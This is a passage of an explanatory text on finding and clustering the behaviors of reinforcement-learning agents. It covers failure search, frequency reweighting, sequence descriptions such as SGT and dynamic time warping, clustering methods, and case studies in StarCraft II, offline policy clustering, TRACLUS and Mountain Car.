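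Spreading a fixed number of episodes over many checkpoints also leaves few for each. If one of 50 checkpoints uses a strategy in 5% of its episodes, that strategy makes up only 0.1% of the pooled data. When Uesato and colleagues used random episodes to compare 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never fell during the test, so the test could not rank those 36.

The choice of opponents raises a similar problem. A fixed opponent makes episodes easier to compare but may never provoke some strategies. For example, an agent can't lure a guard into the side room if the guard never leaves the goal. With varied opponents, two clusters may differ only in what the opponent did. Running every opponent from the same set of starts helps isolate the opponent's effect, but the number of episodes needed grows quickly. Twenty agents form 190 different pairs, so 1,000 episodes allow about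 five per pair.

### Searching for failures

Most randomly collected episodes show ordinary behavior. If the analyst mainly wants failures, searching for starting conditions that cause them can be much faster. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on episodes from earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. They then repeatedly drew a batch of random starting conditions and ran the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. In the humanoid task, this method took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 when starting conditions were chosen at random.

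This works only if the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler search, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused falls during training, found no falls for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those conditions but still fell from others.

A search for failures can also keep finding the same one. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) searched for variety as well as failure, and found up to 83% more unique failures for a self-driving car, and up to 40% more for a parking agent, than a search for failure alone.

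Mazouni and colleagues compared three searches with random testing, at 5,000 tests each. MAP-Elites sorts behavior into a grid and keeps the start with the lowest reward in each cell. Novelty Search ignores reward and looks for behavior unlike what it has already found. MDPFuzz favors starts that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. The numbers of distinct failure-causing starts, relative to random testing, were mixed:

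| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

The gains in behavioral variety were smaller. MAP-Elites filled 7 to 14% more cells of the behavior grid than random testing, and the other two searches mostly matched it. An analyst who wants the whole repertoire therefore misses less by collecting episodes at random than the failure counts suggest. A search for failures would also miss an unexpected strategy that succeeds, such as luring the guard away.

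### Recovering the frequencies

A deliberately varied collection usually contains more strategies, but the size of a cluster no longer tells how common its strategy is. If the analyst knows the sampling probabilities, weights can correct this. Let $p(x)$ be the natural probability of start $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the collection. Each episode gets the weight $w=p(x)/q(x)$, and the natural frequency of cluster $C$ is estimated by

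$$\hat{P}(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{episode } t \text{ is in } C]$$

where the last factor is 1 for episodes in the cluster and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a second guard is present in 2% of natural episodes, and the analyst raises this to 50%. Of 1,000 collected episodes, about 500 then have a second guard. If the agent waits in 400 of these and in no others, it waits in 40% of the collection. Weighting each of the 400 by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 gives a natural frequency of 400 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 1.6%. Rarer behavior is also easier to see in the varied collection, since something the agent does in 5% of episodes with a second guard would occur about 25 times, compared with about once in 1,000 natural episodes.

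The same correction works for checkpoints and opponents if the analyst knows what proportion each should have. It can't recover actions that are missing because the analyst always ran the average action, or starts that were never collected. Underrepresented starts get large weights, so a few episodes can dominate the result.

Many searches choose each start based on earlier results, which makes their sampling probabilities hard to work out. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem when estimating failure rates by accepting random starts with a probability calculated from the predicted risk. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. They also suggest running a random collection alongside the targeted one, which at worst doubles the number of episodes needed. For clustering, the random set can supply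 the frequencies while the targeted set adds strategies the random set missed, as long as each episode is labeled with the set it came from.

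## Describing and grouping whole episodes

Recorded episodes have different lengths, so an algorithm can't compare them by subtracting one from another. The analyst needs either a fixed-length description of each episode or a distance measure that works for episodes of any length.

### Counting features

The simplest description counts what happens. The analyst lists features that are either true or false at each step, such as "the agent is in the side room" or "the agent is attacking", and adds up the steps at which each one is true. A discounted count gives later steps less weight:

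$$\psi_i(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t f_i(t)$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is true at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$, the formula counts the steps where feature $i$ is true. It turns an episode of any length into a list with one number per feature.

Plain counts ignore order. In the guarded-goal game, the agent can fetch the ally and then attack. It could also beat the guard first and fetch the ally afterwards, because the game continues until it steps onto the goal. (That would be pointless, but trained agents do pointless things.) If M is an ordinary move, H is meeting the ally who helps and A is attacking, the two orders might look like this:

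- Help first: M M H M M A
- Attack first: M M A M M H

Both contain four moves, one meeting and one attack, so their plain counts are identical.

Discounting separates them slightly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the counts for H and A are 0.980 and 0.951 if the agent gets help first, and the values swap if it attacks first. A lower discount factor widens the gap, but then events late in a long episode add almost nothing to the counts. Discounted counts also mix how often something happens with when it happens. With $\gamma=0.99$, a single attack at step 0 and two attacks at steps 68 and 70 both give a count of about 1.

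### Scoring what follows what

Sequence Graph Transform (SGT) describes the order directly. Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar (2016), in *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)*, developed it for sequences of symbols such as page visits and proteins. For every ordered pair of symbols $u$ and $v$, the transform finds each case in which $v$ comes later than $u$. It gives each case a weight that shrinks exponentially with the gap between them, and averages the weights:

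$$\psi_{uv}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\Lambda_{uv}|}\sum_{(l,m)\in\Lambda_{uv}}e^{-\kappa|m-l|}$$

$\Lambda_{uv}$ is the set of all position pairs with $u$ at position $l$ and $v$ at a later position $m$, and $\kappa$ determines how quickly the weight falls. (Sequeira and colleagues, who use the transform in their StarCraft study, print the base as $\epsilon$, but the original formula has $e$, about 2.718.)

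With $\kappa=1$, the help-first sequence has $\psi_{HA}=e^{-3}=0.050$, because the attack comes three steps after the meeting. Its $\psi_{AH}$ is 0, because no meeting follows an attack. The attack-first sequence has these two values reversed, so the two orders now have different descriptions.

If symbols repeat, the average includes every pair in which the second symbol follows the first. In an example from Ranjan and colleagues, A occurs at positions 2, 3 and 6 and B at positions 5 and 8. B follows A in five pairs, with gaps of 3, 2, 6, 5 and 2, and their average weight is 0.066.

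Their program also takes the $\kappa$-th root of each average to make the values comparable across settings. The root cancels $\kappa$ for a pair that occurs only once. If a pair occurs many times, a high $\kappa$ makes the closest occurrences dominate. The researchers chose among $\kappa$ values of 1, 5 and 10 in their tests, and found that small changes in $\kappa$ made little difference.

Even the lowest of these settings gives distant events almost no weight. If the agent needs 20 steps to get from the ally to the guard, $e^{-20}$ is about two in a billion, which is hard to distinguish from the 0 for an agent that never met the ally. An analyst can choose a smaller $\kappa$, such as 0.1, which gives $e^{-2}=0.135$. The analyst can also drop the ordinary moves, so that the attack directly follows the meeting.

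The formula above is sensitive to length, since long sequences contain many distant pairs that lower the average. Multiplying the result by the length of the sequence removes most of this effect, but the original formula is better when length is meaningful. In an example from Ranjan and colleagues using login records, a user who types a password twice has probably made a mistake, while someone who repeats the same two events dozens of times may be guessing passwords.

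The same researchers tested the transform on 115 network logs, of which about 13 (11.3%) contained attacks. With the transform, a classifier trained on labeled examples reached an F1 score of 90%, compared with at most 64% using counts of single events and short runs of events. F1 penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. The difference is large, but the sample of attacks is small, and classifying with labels is easier than finding groups without them.

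### Allowing for differences in speed

Dynamic time warping compares two episodes directly instead of describing each one separately. It is useful when the agent may follow the same route at different speeds. The algorithm matches every step of one episode with one or more steps of the other. The first steps must match each other, as must the last steps, and the matching cannot go backwards in time. The distance between the episodes is the smallest total difference between matched steps that these rules allow.

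The algorithm finds this total by filling in a table. If $d(x_i,y_j)$ is the difference between step $i$ of one episode and step $j$ of the other, then

$$D(i,j)=d(x_i,y_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The table starts with $D(0,0)=0$ and the rest of row 0 and column 0 set to infinity. Its last entry is the distance between the episodes.

Suppose we record the agent's distance from the goal at each step. A direct approach gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and an approach with a pause gives 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Matching all three 3s in the second list to the single 3 in the first makes the distance between the lists 0. Changes of order do increase the distance between sequences. Suppose one agent goes from the start to the side room and then to the guard, while another goes from the start to the guard and then to the side room. If each mismatch adds 1, the distance between their sequences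 is 2.

Ignoring speed is a disadvantage if timing is part of the strategy. An agent that waits until a guard looks away might be using quite a different strategy from one that walks the same path without stopping, but dynamic time warping gives them a distance of 0 unless the description includes the guard's behavior.

The method can also be slow. With 900 episodes there are 404,550 pairs, and if each episode has 150 steps, every pair needs a table with 22,500 entries, or about 9 billion entries in total. The method produces distances between episodes rather than a list of numbers for each one, so it suits algorithms that need only distances, not those that calculate averages.

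### Forming the groups

Four episodes from the guarded-goal game are enough to show how the common algorithms work. As before, each description gives the number of steps and the number of steps in the side room:

| Episode | Description |
|---|---|
| Quick attack | (6, 0) |
| Slower attack | (12, 0) |
| Attack with the ally | (30, 4) |
| Waiting | (50, 0) |

**K-means** needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It picks $k$ starting centers and assigns each episode to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its episodes, and repeats the assigning and moving until no episode changes groups. The aim is to minimize the sum of squared distances between episodes and their centers.

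The k-means result depends on the starting centers. With $k=2$ and starting centers at the quick attack and the ally episode, k-means puts the two attacks in one group and the ally and waiting episodes in the other, with a sum of squares of 226. If it starts from the slower attack and the waiting episode, it puts the waiting episode in its own group and the other three together, with a sum of 323. Further iterations change neither grouping. Analysts therefore usually run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest sum.

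**Hierarchical clustering** repeatedly merges the two closest groups, as in *Learning from the Test*. A linkage rule defines the distance between groups with several members. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between members of the two groups, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward's rule instead chooses the merge that increases the k-means sum of squares the least.

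In the example, every rule first merges the two attacks. The ally episode is 20.4 from the waiting episode. Its distance from the merged attacks is 18.4 under single linkage, 21.4 under average linkage and 24.3 under complete linkage, so single linkage groups it with the attacks and the other two rules group it with the waiting episode. In general, single linkage can connect very different episodes through a chain of intermediate ones, while complete linkage tends to form compact groups.

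**Mixture models** treat each group as a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with its own center and spread, and give each group a share of all episodes. The algorithm calculates the probability that each episode belongs to each group, re-estimates the centers, spreads and shares from those probabilities, then repeats both steps.

A mixture model allows groups to differ in how much they vary. Suppose direct attacks make up 70% of episodes and last 10 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Attacks with the ally make up the other 30% and last 30 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 8. An episode of 16 steps is closer to the direct-attack average, so k-means would group it with the direct attacks. But it is three standard deviations from that average and fewer than two from the other, and a mixture model gives it a 68% chance of belonging to the ally group. Describing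 the full spread of one group takes 8.7 million numbers if each episode is described by 4,179, as in the StarCraft study, so the analyst would have to shorten the episode descriptions or restrict the shapes of the groups.

**Density-based clustering** looks for crowded regions. In DBSCAN, its best-known form, the analyst chooses a radius and a minimum number of episodes. An episode is a core point if at least that many episodes, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, and any other episode within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster. The rest are noise. With a radius of 7 and a minimum of two, the attacks in the example form a cluster, and the ally and waiting episodes are noise. The analyst doesn't need to choose the number of clusters, but a group with fewer episodes than the minimum can't form a cluster.

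All these results depend on how the two numbers are scaled. Episodes differ by at most 44 steps in length and at most 4 steps in the side room, so length dominates the distances. A common correction is min-max scaling, which subtracts each number's smallest value and divides by its range, so that both numbers run from 0 to 1. The waiting episode is then 0.86 from the slower attack and 1.10 from the ally episode. Single, complete and average linkage all now group it with the attacks, because neither it nor the attacks visited the side room.

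### Choosing the number of groups

The Calinski-Harabasz score compares how far apart the groups are with how spread out each one is. For $n$ episodes in $k$ groups,

$$CH=\frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

$W$ is the sum of squared distances from each episode to the center of its group. $B$ is the sum of squared distances from each group's center to the overall center, weighted by the number of episodes in the group. Higher scores mean tighter, better separated groups. The analyst calculates the score for several values of $k$ and chooses the value with the highest score.

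For the four unscaled episodes, $B+W$ is always 1,191. The better grouping into two has $W=226$ and scores 965/113 = 8.5. Putting the two attacks together and each of the other two episodes in its own group gives $W=18$ and a score of 586.5/18 = 32.6. The score is highest for these three groups, which match the three ways of playing.

The formula divides by $k-1$, so it gives no score for a single group, and an agent with only one strategy will still appear to have at least two. The score also can't show whether the description was suitable, since it only measures how well the groups separate under that description. It usually uses straight-line distances, which may differ from the distance the analyst used for clustering.

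### Clusters in StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues combined several of these methods. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for their StarCraft II combat task and had three agents play each one: the expert with the six hand-written rules, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that chose its actions at random. The expert destroyed the enemy command center in 52% of episodes, the trained agent in 13% and the random agent in 4%. The trained agent ran out of time in 64% of its episodes.

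A program described each step with 51 features. Twenty-five were conditions, such as whether a Starport was present or whether the command center had defenders. The other 26 concerned the agent's actions, such as whether its ground units were advancing on the command center. The researchers used SGT with $\kappa=1$ for the actions and discounted counts with $\gamma=0.99$ for the conditions. They also tried SGT for all features, but the clusters were less distinct and the calculation took longer.

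After the program removed constant values, each expert episode had 4,179 numbers and each episode of the trained agent had 5,365. The researchers scaled these numbers to between 0 and 1. They then clustered 900 episodes per agent using complete linkage and cosine distance, which compares the proportions of two lists rather than their sizes. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine distance of 0. The researchers tried two to ten clusters, and the Calinski-Harabasz score was highest at four for both agents.

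To interpret the clusters, they watched replays and drew maps showing where units tended to be early and late in the episodes:

| Agent | Episodes | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 245 | With the way blocked and no Starport, often takes a side building but usually loses all its units |
| Expert | 224 | Stays in place, or takes a side building and then stops |
| Expert | 224 | With the way clear, advances on the command center |
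| Expert | 207 | Captures the Starport and destroys the command center with aircraft |
| Trained | 535 | Tries for a side building, then wanders around the middle |
| Trained | 158 | Captures the Starport and attacks with aircraft |
| Trained | 2 | Too few episodes to characterize |
| Trained | 205 | Loses all its units while attacking a side building |

The expert is a useful test case because its rules are known. Its clusters are recognizable but don't correspond one to one with the rules. Capturing the Starport and attacking with aircraft are separate rules, but the first makes the second possible, so they form one cluster. Doing nothing and attacking a weakly defended side building are also separate rules, but both occur in the cautious cluster.

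The expert's clusters were tighter and better separated than the trained agent's. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring number of clusters can be a good indication of how many different strategies an agent has. The expert's results fit this conclusion fairly well, but the trained agent's four clusters are too uneven to count as four strategies.

### Describing clusters with formulas

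Interpreting replays depends on the viewer's judgment, so the researchers also searched for formulas that describe each cluster. They used temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time with operators such as "at the next step", "until", "eventually" and "always". Because a trained agent rarely does anything all the time, they added a softer version of "always" that requires an action to occur in only a given share of steps, from 70 to 100%.

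The search used two templates. One looks for an action that follows a condition:

$$F\big(C \wedge X(G_{[0,d;\,r]}A)\big)$$

This means that at some point condition $C$ is true and, from the next step, the agent takes action $A$ in at least a fraction $r$ of the steps over a period of length $d$. The other template describes an action that the agent keeps taking until a goal is met.

A formula might fit a cluster simply because it fits almost any play. The researchers therefore compared the share $p$ of the cluster's episodes that satisfy it with the share $q$ of the random agent's episodes that do. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, the formula's score is

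$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A formula scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, if it is true of every episode in the cluster and half of the random agent's episodes. The highest scores in the study are 23.03, which is $\ln 10^{10}$. This seems to be a ceiling, because the program replaces a share of zero with a tiny positive number to keep the score finite.

The formulas were most convincing for the expert's Starport cluster. In all of its episodes, the aircraft targeted the command center at least 70% of the time until the center fell, a pattern that almost none of the random agent's episodes fit. A similar pattern for ground units, with a threshold of 90%, fit 71% of episodes in the direct-attack cluster and 1% of the random agent's.

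The cautious cluster was less uniform. Its best formulas, which described ground units that did nothing for 200 steps, held in only 34 to 45% of its episodes. This fits the mixed behavior in the replays.

The formulas also show that the expert's 245-episode cluster contains both wins and losses, because the command center fell in 40% of its episodes. It fell in 72% of the direct-attack episodes and all of the Starport episodes. These three clusters account for about 466 victories, or 52% of the 900 episodes, which matches the expert's overall win rate. The cautious cluster must therefore contain almost no victories.

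For the trained agent's largest cluster, one formula described units that kept advancing on a side building until they were close to it. It held in 53% of episodes, compared with 14% for the random agent. No formula described the wandering, and the researchers suggest that the agent was indecisive without aircraft rather than following a learned plan. They may be right, but the search could only find patterns that fit the two templates and the 51 features, so an agent waiting for something that no feature recorded would look just as aimless.

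The labels on the published formulas for the trained agent's two other ground-force clusters appear to be swapped. A formula can be true of only 0, 50 or 100% of the episodes in a two-episode cluster, but the table gives values such as 86% and 96% for that cluster, while every value for the 205-episode cluster is 50 or 100%. The formulas labeled as belonging to the two-episode cluster also include the loss of all the agent's units, which matches the researchers' description of the 205 defeats.

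If the labels are swapped, both side buildings fell in the two unexplained episodes, and the agent at some point had the stronger force. But the agent destroyed both side buildings in 5% of its episodes, about 45 out of 900, so this doesn't explain why these two were separated from the rest.

### Scenarios in the clusters

The StarCraft clusters partly group episodes by scenario rather than by the choices made in them. The expert's direct-attack cluster contains scenarios with a clear path to the command center, and the 245-episode cluster contains scenarios with a blocked path and no Starport. The descriptions included those conditions.

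Only 60 of the 4,179 numbers for each expert episode come from conditions, but they may have had a disproportionate influence. After scaling, a condition that is true throughout a long episode has a value close to 1, and one that is never true has a value of 0. Many of the SGT values are probably much closer together, because pairs of distant events add almost nothing to them.

Leaving out the conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because the action features also contain information about the scenario. An agent can advance on a Starport only if there is one, and can attack with aircraft only after capturing the Starport. The expert's strategy is hard to separate from the scenario even in principle, because its rules determine what it does in each situation. Its clusters still show which strategy goes with which scenario, but they don't show that the agent had a choice.

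The formulas have the same weakness, because the researchers compared each cluster with all of the random agent's episodes, including those from different scenarios. "No Starport is present" was true at some point in 72% of the cautious episodes and 54% of the random agent's, but part of that difference may come from the scenarios in the cluster rather than the expert's actions. All three agents played the same 1,000 scenarios, so it would be fairer to compare each cluster with the random agent's episodes from matching scenarios.

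### Grouping episodes by policy

A different approach is to group episodes by the policy that probably produced them. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a dataset contains episodes from $k$ policies without labels. Their first method, policy-guided k-means, replaces the centers of k-means with neural networks that imitate the agent:

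1. Assign the episodes to $k$ groups at random.
2. Train one network per group to predict the agent's action from the state.
3. Move each episode to the group whose network gives its actions the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no episode moves.

The method maximizes

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{ij}\sum_{t}\log \pi_j(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if episode $i$ is in group $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_j$ is the network for group $j$.

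This works because, in the first section's formula for the probability of a trajectory, the starting state and the environment's responses contribute the same factors whichever policy is acting. Those factors cancel when the algorithm compares policies, leaving only the agent's choices. An unlucky fight can therefore make two episodes look very different without making them any less likely to come from the same policy.

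If each network fits its group as well as possible, every round increases $J$, and there are only $k^N$ ways to assign $N$ episodes, so the process must eventually stop. It stopped within 20 rounds in the experiments, but it can stop at a poor result. Hu and colleagues therefore ran it several times and kept the run with the highest $J$, which doesn't require knowing the true policies. They also found it helpful to start with slightly too many groups and merge the most similar ones. This requires a target number of groups, which an analyst studying an unfamiliar dataset may not have.

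Their second method, the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder, uses a single pair of networks. The encoder compresses an episode into a short list of numbers, and the decoder predicts each action from that list and the current state. Because the decoder already has the state, the list mainly needs to record how the agent chooses actions. A penalty pulls each list toward the nearest of $k$ centers, and another term keeps the centers from collapsing into one point.

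The researchers tested both methods on simulated robots and small navigation tasks. Each robot dataset mixed episodes from a moderately skilled policy and an expert one, and each navigation dataset contained three to five policies. They measured agreement with the true policies by normalized mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,L)=\frac{2\,I(C,L)}{H(C)+H(L)}$$

$I(C,L)$ is the information that clusters $C$ and true labels $L$ share, and $H$ is the amount of information in each. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated groupings score 0. The table compares the new methods with Deep Embedded Clustering, which learns descriptions and groups together, and with k-means on the return alone:

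| Task | Policy-guided k-means | Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder | Deep Embedded Clustering | Return only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.28 | – |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.26 | – |
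| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.28 | – |

Ant and Takeball are better evidence than HalfCheetah, where the return alone separates the two policies almost as well. In Takeball, four policies each collect a different ball before going to the same destination, and both new methods recovered the policies perfectly.

The figures for policy-guided k-means come from the best of several runs. Single runs averaged only 0.50 on HalfCheetah and 0.26 on Hopper, though about a quarter of the Hopper runs were nearly perfect. An analyst who ran it once could easily get a useless grouping. Choosing the best run by training loss wouldn't be reliable for the autoencoder, at least on Extra and Pathfollowing, where the loss had no clear relation to how well it recovered the policies.

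Both methods did badly on Pathfollowing. Its three policies differ only near the start, so one network can imitate all of them with few mistakes, and separating them improves $J$ very little. Clustering could miss a brief but important decision for the same reason if the rest of a long episode is routine.

There may also be more than one correct way to group the episodes. Two episodes conflict if the agent takes different actions in the same state, because a policy that always chooses the same action in a given state couldn't have produced both. Suppose one episode goes left from the start, another goes right, and a third begins elsewhere and shares no states with either. The third is compatible with both, so the data don't determine which one it belongs with. Hu and colleagues show that finding groups without conflicts is equivalent to coloring a graph so that connected nodes have different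 colors, a problem with no known fast solution in general.

In an earlier version of Takeball, the four numbered balls were shuffled among four fixed positions, and each original policy went for the ball with its own number. The algorithm instead learned four policies that each went to a fixed position, which is easier to imitate. Both sets of policies generate the same episodes. From random starting groups, the algorithm almost always learned the position-based policies. It learned the number-based policies only if the starting groups already matched them with a score above 0.6.

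Grouping episodes by policy helps separate the agents or checkpoints in a mixed dataset, but it can miss different strategies within one policy. For example, one set of rules produced all 900 of the StarCraft expert's episodes, so a perfect grouping by policy would put them in a single cluster.

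## Clustering parts of episodes

A single episode often contains several behaviors. In the guarded-goal game, an agent may walk to the side room, bring the ally back, circle the guard and then attack. A description of the whole episode mixes these behaviors together, so a short one barely affects it. If the agent circles the guard for 4 steps out of 50, circling takes up only 8% of the episode, and ordinary differences in walking distance could easily outweigh it in counts for the whole episode. Cutting episodes into segments and clustering those makes such a maneuver easier to find, because circling can take up all of a four-step segment.

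Segments also help when episodes have only one part in common. Lee, Han and Whang (2007), in *Trajectory Clustering*, describe five trajectories that share a stretch but otherwise go in different directions. Clustering whole trajectories would miss the shared stretch. Lee and colleagues point out that it is hard to know which parts are uninteresting enough to trim before clustering, and that trimming rules out unexpected results.

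Cutting episodes into segments is a poor choice when a strategy depends on the order of events, because clusters of segments lose that order, just as plain counts do. To keep the order, the analyst has to record each segment's position in its episode as well as its cluster.

### Where to cut

The simplest method divides each episode into windows of a fixed length, which often overlap. It doesn't require knowing where behaviors begin, but a window can include the end of one behavior and the start of the next. If an agent moves right for five steps and then left for five at the same speed, its average velocity over the ten steps is zero, as if it had stood still. A three-step maneuver also fills at most 30% of a ten-step window. Shorter windows reduce both problems but split long behaviors into pieces that may mean little on their own.

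Another method cuts an episode where some measured quantity changes sharply, so segments can have any length. The choice of quantity affects where the cuts fall. If it is direction, an agent that turns to get around a wall starts a new segment even though it is still heading for the goal. The method also makes no cut when an agent gives up on the ally and continues straight toward the guard, even though its aim has changed. Gradual changes in the quantity may not produce a cut either.

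A third method first assigns each step or short window to a cluster, then cuts wherever the cluster changes. Clustering mistakes therefore create false cuts, so if an agent's steps are labeled A, A, A, B, A, A, A and the B is a mistake, one segment becomes three. The method may also split stepping back and forth in front of the guard into many tiny segments, or merge fetching two objects in a row into one long segment.

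Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use this third method. One neural network converts each step, together with the steps before it, into one of a fixed set of codes, and another predicts the following states from the codes. Small differences in earlier steps can give the same behavior different codes, so the researchers merge the codes into clusters. They warn that merging codes only by how often one follows another can go wrong in both directions. Minor variations can split one behavior, and two behaviors that often follow each other can end up together. They therefore also use the distance between codes $c_i$ and $c_j$:

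$$w_{ij}=\mathrm{Count}(c_i\to c_j)+\lambda\|c_i-c_j\|^2$$

The first term is the normalized frequency with which $c_j$ follows $c_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of distance. The algorithm tends to group codes with high weights between them. But as printed, the formula gives more distant codes a higher weight if $\lambda$ is positive, which is the opposite of what the researchers intend, so either $\lambda$ has to be negative or the formula contains an error.

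Shorter segments do not always seem easier to interpret. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the method produced separate clusters for moving down, left and right, and another for refilling oxygen. The direction clusters are too simple to count as strategies, and the researchers gave two other clusters the same vague label, "Exploration Variety". For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they describe one cluster as running on the front legs in a caption but on the hind legs in a table.

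### How TRACLUS works

Lee and colleagues' TRACLUS algorithm cuts each trajectory at points of change, replaces it with a chain of straight lines, and then groups similar lines from all the trajectories.

The algorithm calls the points where it cuts characteristic points. More cuts follow the original path more closely but produce more lines. To balance the two, TRACLUS looks for cuts that minimize

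$$\sum_j \log_2 \mathrm{len}(S_j)+\sum_j\sum_{s\in S_j}\left[\log_2 d_\perp(S_j,s)+\log_2 d_\theta(S_j,s)\right]$$

where $S_j$ is one of the straight lines and $s$ is an original step that it replaces. The first sum is the cost of describing the lines, and the second is the cost of describing how far the original steps deviate from them in position and angle.

Trying every combination of cuts would take too long, so TRACLUS extends a line one point at a time. When the line needs a longer description than the original steps, the algorithm cuts at the previous point and starts again from there. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the cuts it chooses also appear in the exact solution.

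The distance between two line segments has three parts:

$$d_\perp=\frac{l_1^2+l_2^2}{l_1+l_2},\qquad d_\parallel=\min(m_1,m_2),\qquad d_\theta=\|L\|\sin\theta$$

The perpendicular distance $d_\perp$ uses $l_1$ and $l_2$, the distances from the two ends of the shorter segment to the line through the longer one. For the parallel distance $d_\parallel$, we project both ends onto that line and measure how far each projection is from the nearest end of the longer segment, which gives $m_1$ and $m_2$. The angle distance $d_\theta$ uses the length $\|L\|$ of the shorter segment and the angle $\theta$ between the two segments. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, $d_\theta$ is $\|L\|$. By default, the total distance is the sum of the three.

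Suppose one segment runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and another from (2, 1) to (6, 4). The ends of the second segment are 1 and 4 away from the first, so $d_\perp=17/5=3.4$. Their projections onto the first segment are 2 and 4 from its nearest end, so $d_\parallel=2$. The second segment has length 5 and $\sin\theta=0.6$, so $d_\theta=3$, and the total is 8.4. If an agent travels along the second segment in the opposite direction, $d_\theta$ rises to 5 and the total to 10.4.

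Very short segments may link two segments that point in quite different directions, because $d_\theta$ can't exceed the length of the shorter segment. A segment of length 0.5, for example, is treated as almost parallel to everything near it. Lee and colleagues found that making segments 20 to 30% longer, by cutting trajectories less often, generally improved the clusters.

TRACLUS groups line segments, not whole episodes, with DBSCAN, which labels each segment as core, border (not core itself, but within the radius of a core segment) or noise. It then discards any cluster whose segments come from too few different trajectories. This rule prevents one long trajectory from forming a cluster alone, but it also discards a maneuver that an agent repeats thirty times in one episode and never uses in any other episode.

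The radius strongly affects the number of clusters. In the tracks of 570 Atlantic hurricanes, Lee and colleagues found nine clusters with a radius of 25, seven with 30 and three with 35. They suggest estimating the radius with a statistical rule, then visually inspecting the results for several nearby values. They also note that TRACLUS mainly suits straight motion and ignores time. It therefore could not distinguish an agent that creeps up on a guard from one that charges at it along the same path.

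### The Mountain Car study

Lee and colleagues tested TRACLUS on the tracks of hurricanes, elk and deer, but the points in a trajectory don't have to be positions on a map. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) applied it to activations, the numbers that a neural network's units produce.

They used Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach the top of the hill on the right side of a valley. If it doesn't have enough energy to drive straight up, it first has to reverse up the hill on the left. The agent controls only the car's acceleration to the left or right. It receives 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step, so a higher return means a faster arrival.

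The researchers trained a policy for 100,000 steps, saved it every 1,000 steps and kept the best version. They then ran it from 100 starting states, taken from a uniform grid of positions and velocities, and always used the policy's average action. At every step, they recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer, so each episode became a path through a 64-dimensional space.

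Distances tend to be less useful in so many dimensions, and some of the 64 units always gave the same output or closely followed other units. To decide how many dimensions to keep, Remman and Lekkas used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation in the data. Thirteen of these sums captured about 99.9% of the variation, a threshold the researchers had chosen by trial and error.

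They did the actual reduction with PaCMAP, a method from *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). PaCMAP gives every point a position in the smaller space, then adjusts the positions to minimize

$$w_N\sum_{\text{near}}\frac{d}{10+d}+w_M\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\frac{d}{10000+d}+w_F\sum_{\text{far}}\frac{1}{1+d}$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two points in the smaller space, and the weights $w_N$, $w_M$ and $w_F$ change on a fixed schedule. Near pairs are close neighbors in the original data. Each mid-near pair joins a point to the second closest of six randomly drawn points. Far pairs are random points that aren't neighbors. The first two sums pull pairs together and the third pushes pairs apart. The pull on near pairs fades when they are far apart, while the pull on mid-near pairs works over much longer distances and helps preserve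 the overall layout.

PaCMAP doesn't preserve the original distances, so its settings affect which clusters appear. The number of neighbors mattered most, and Remman and Lekkas tried many values before picking the one whose two-dimensional plot separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories orderly. Choosing the value this way makes well-separated clusters more likely, even if the policy's behaviors are less distinct than the clusters.

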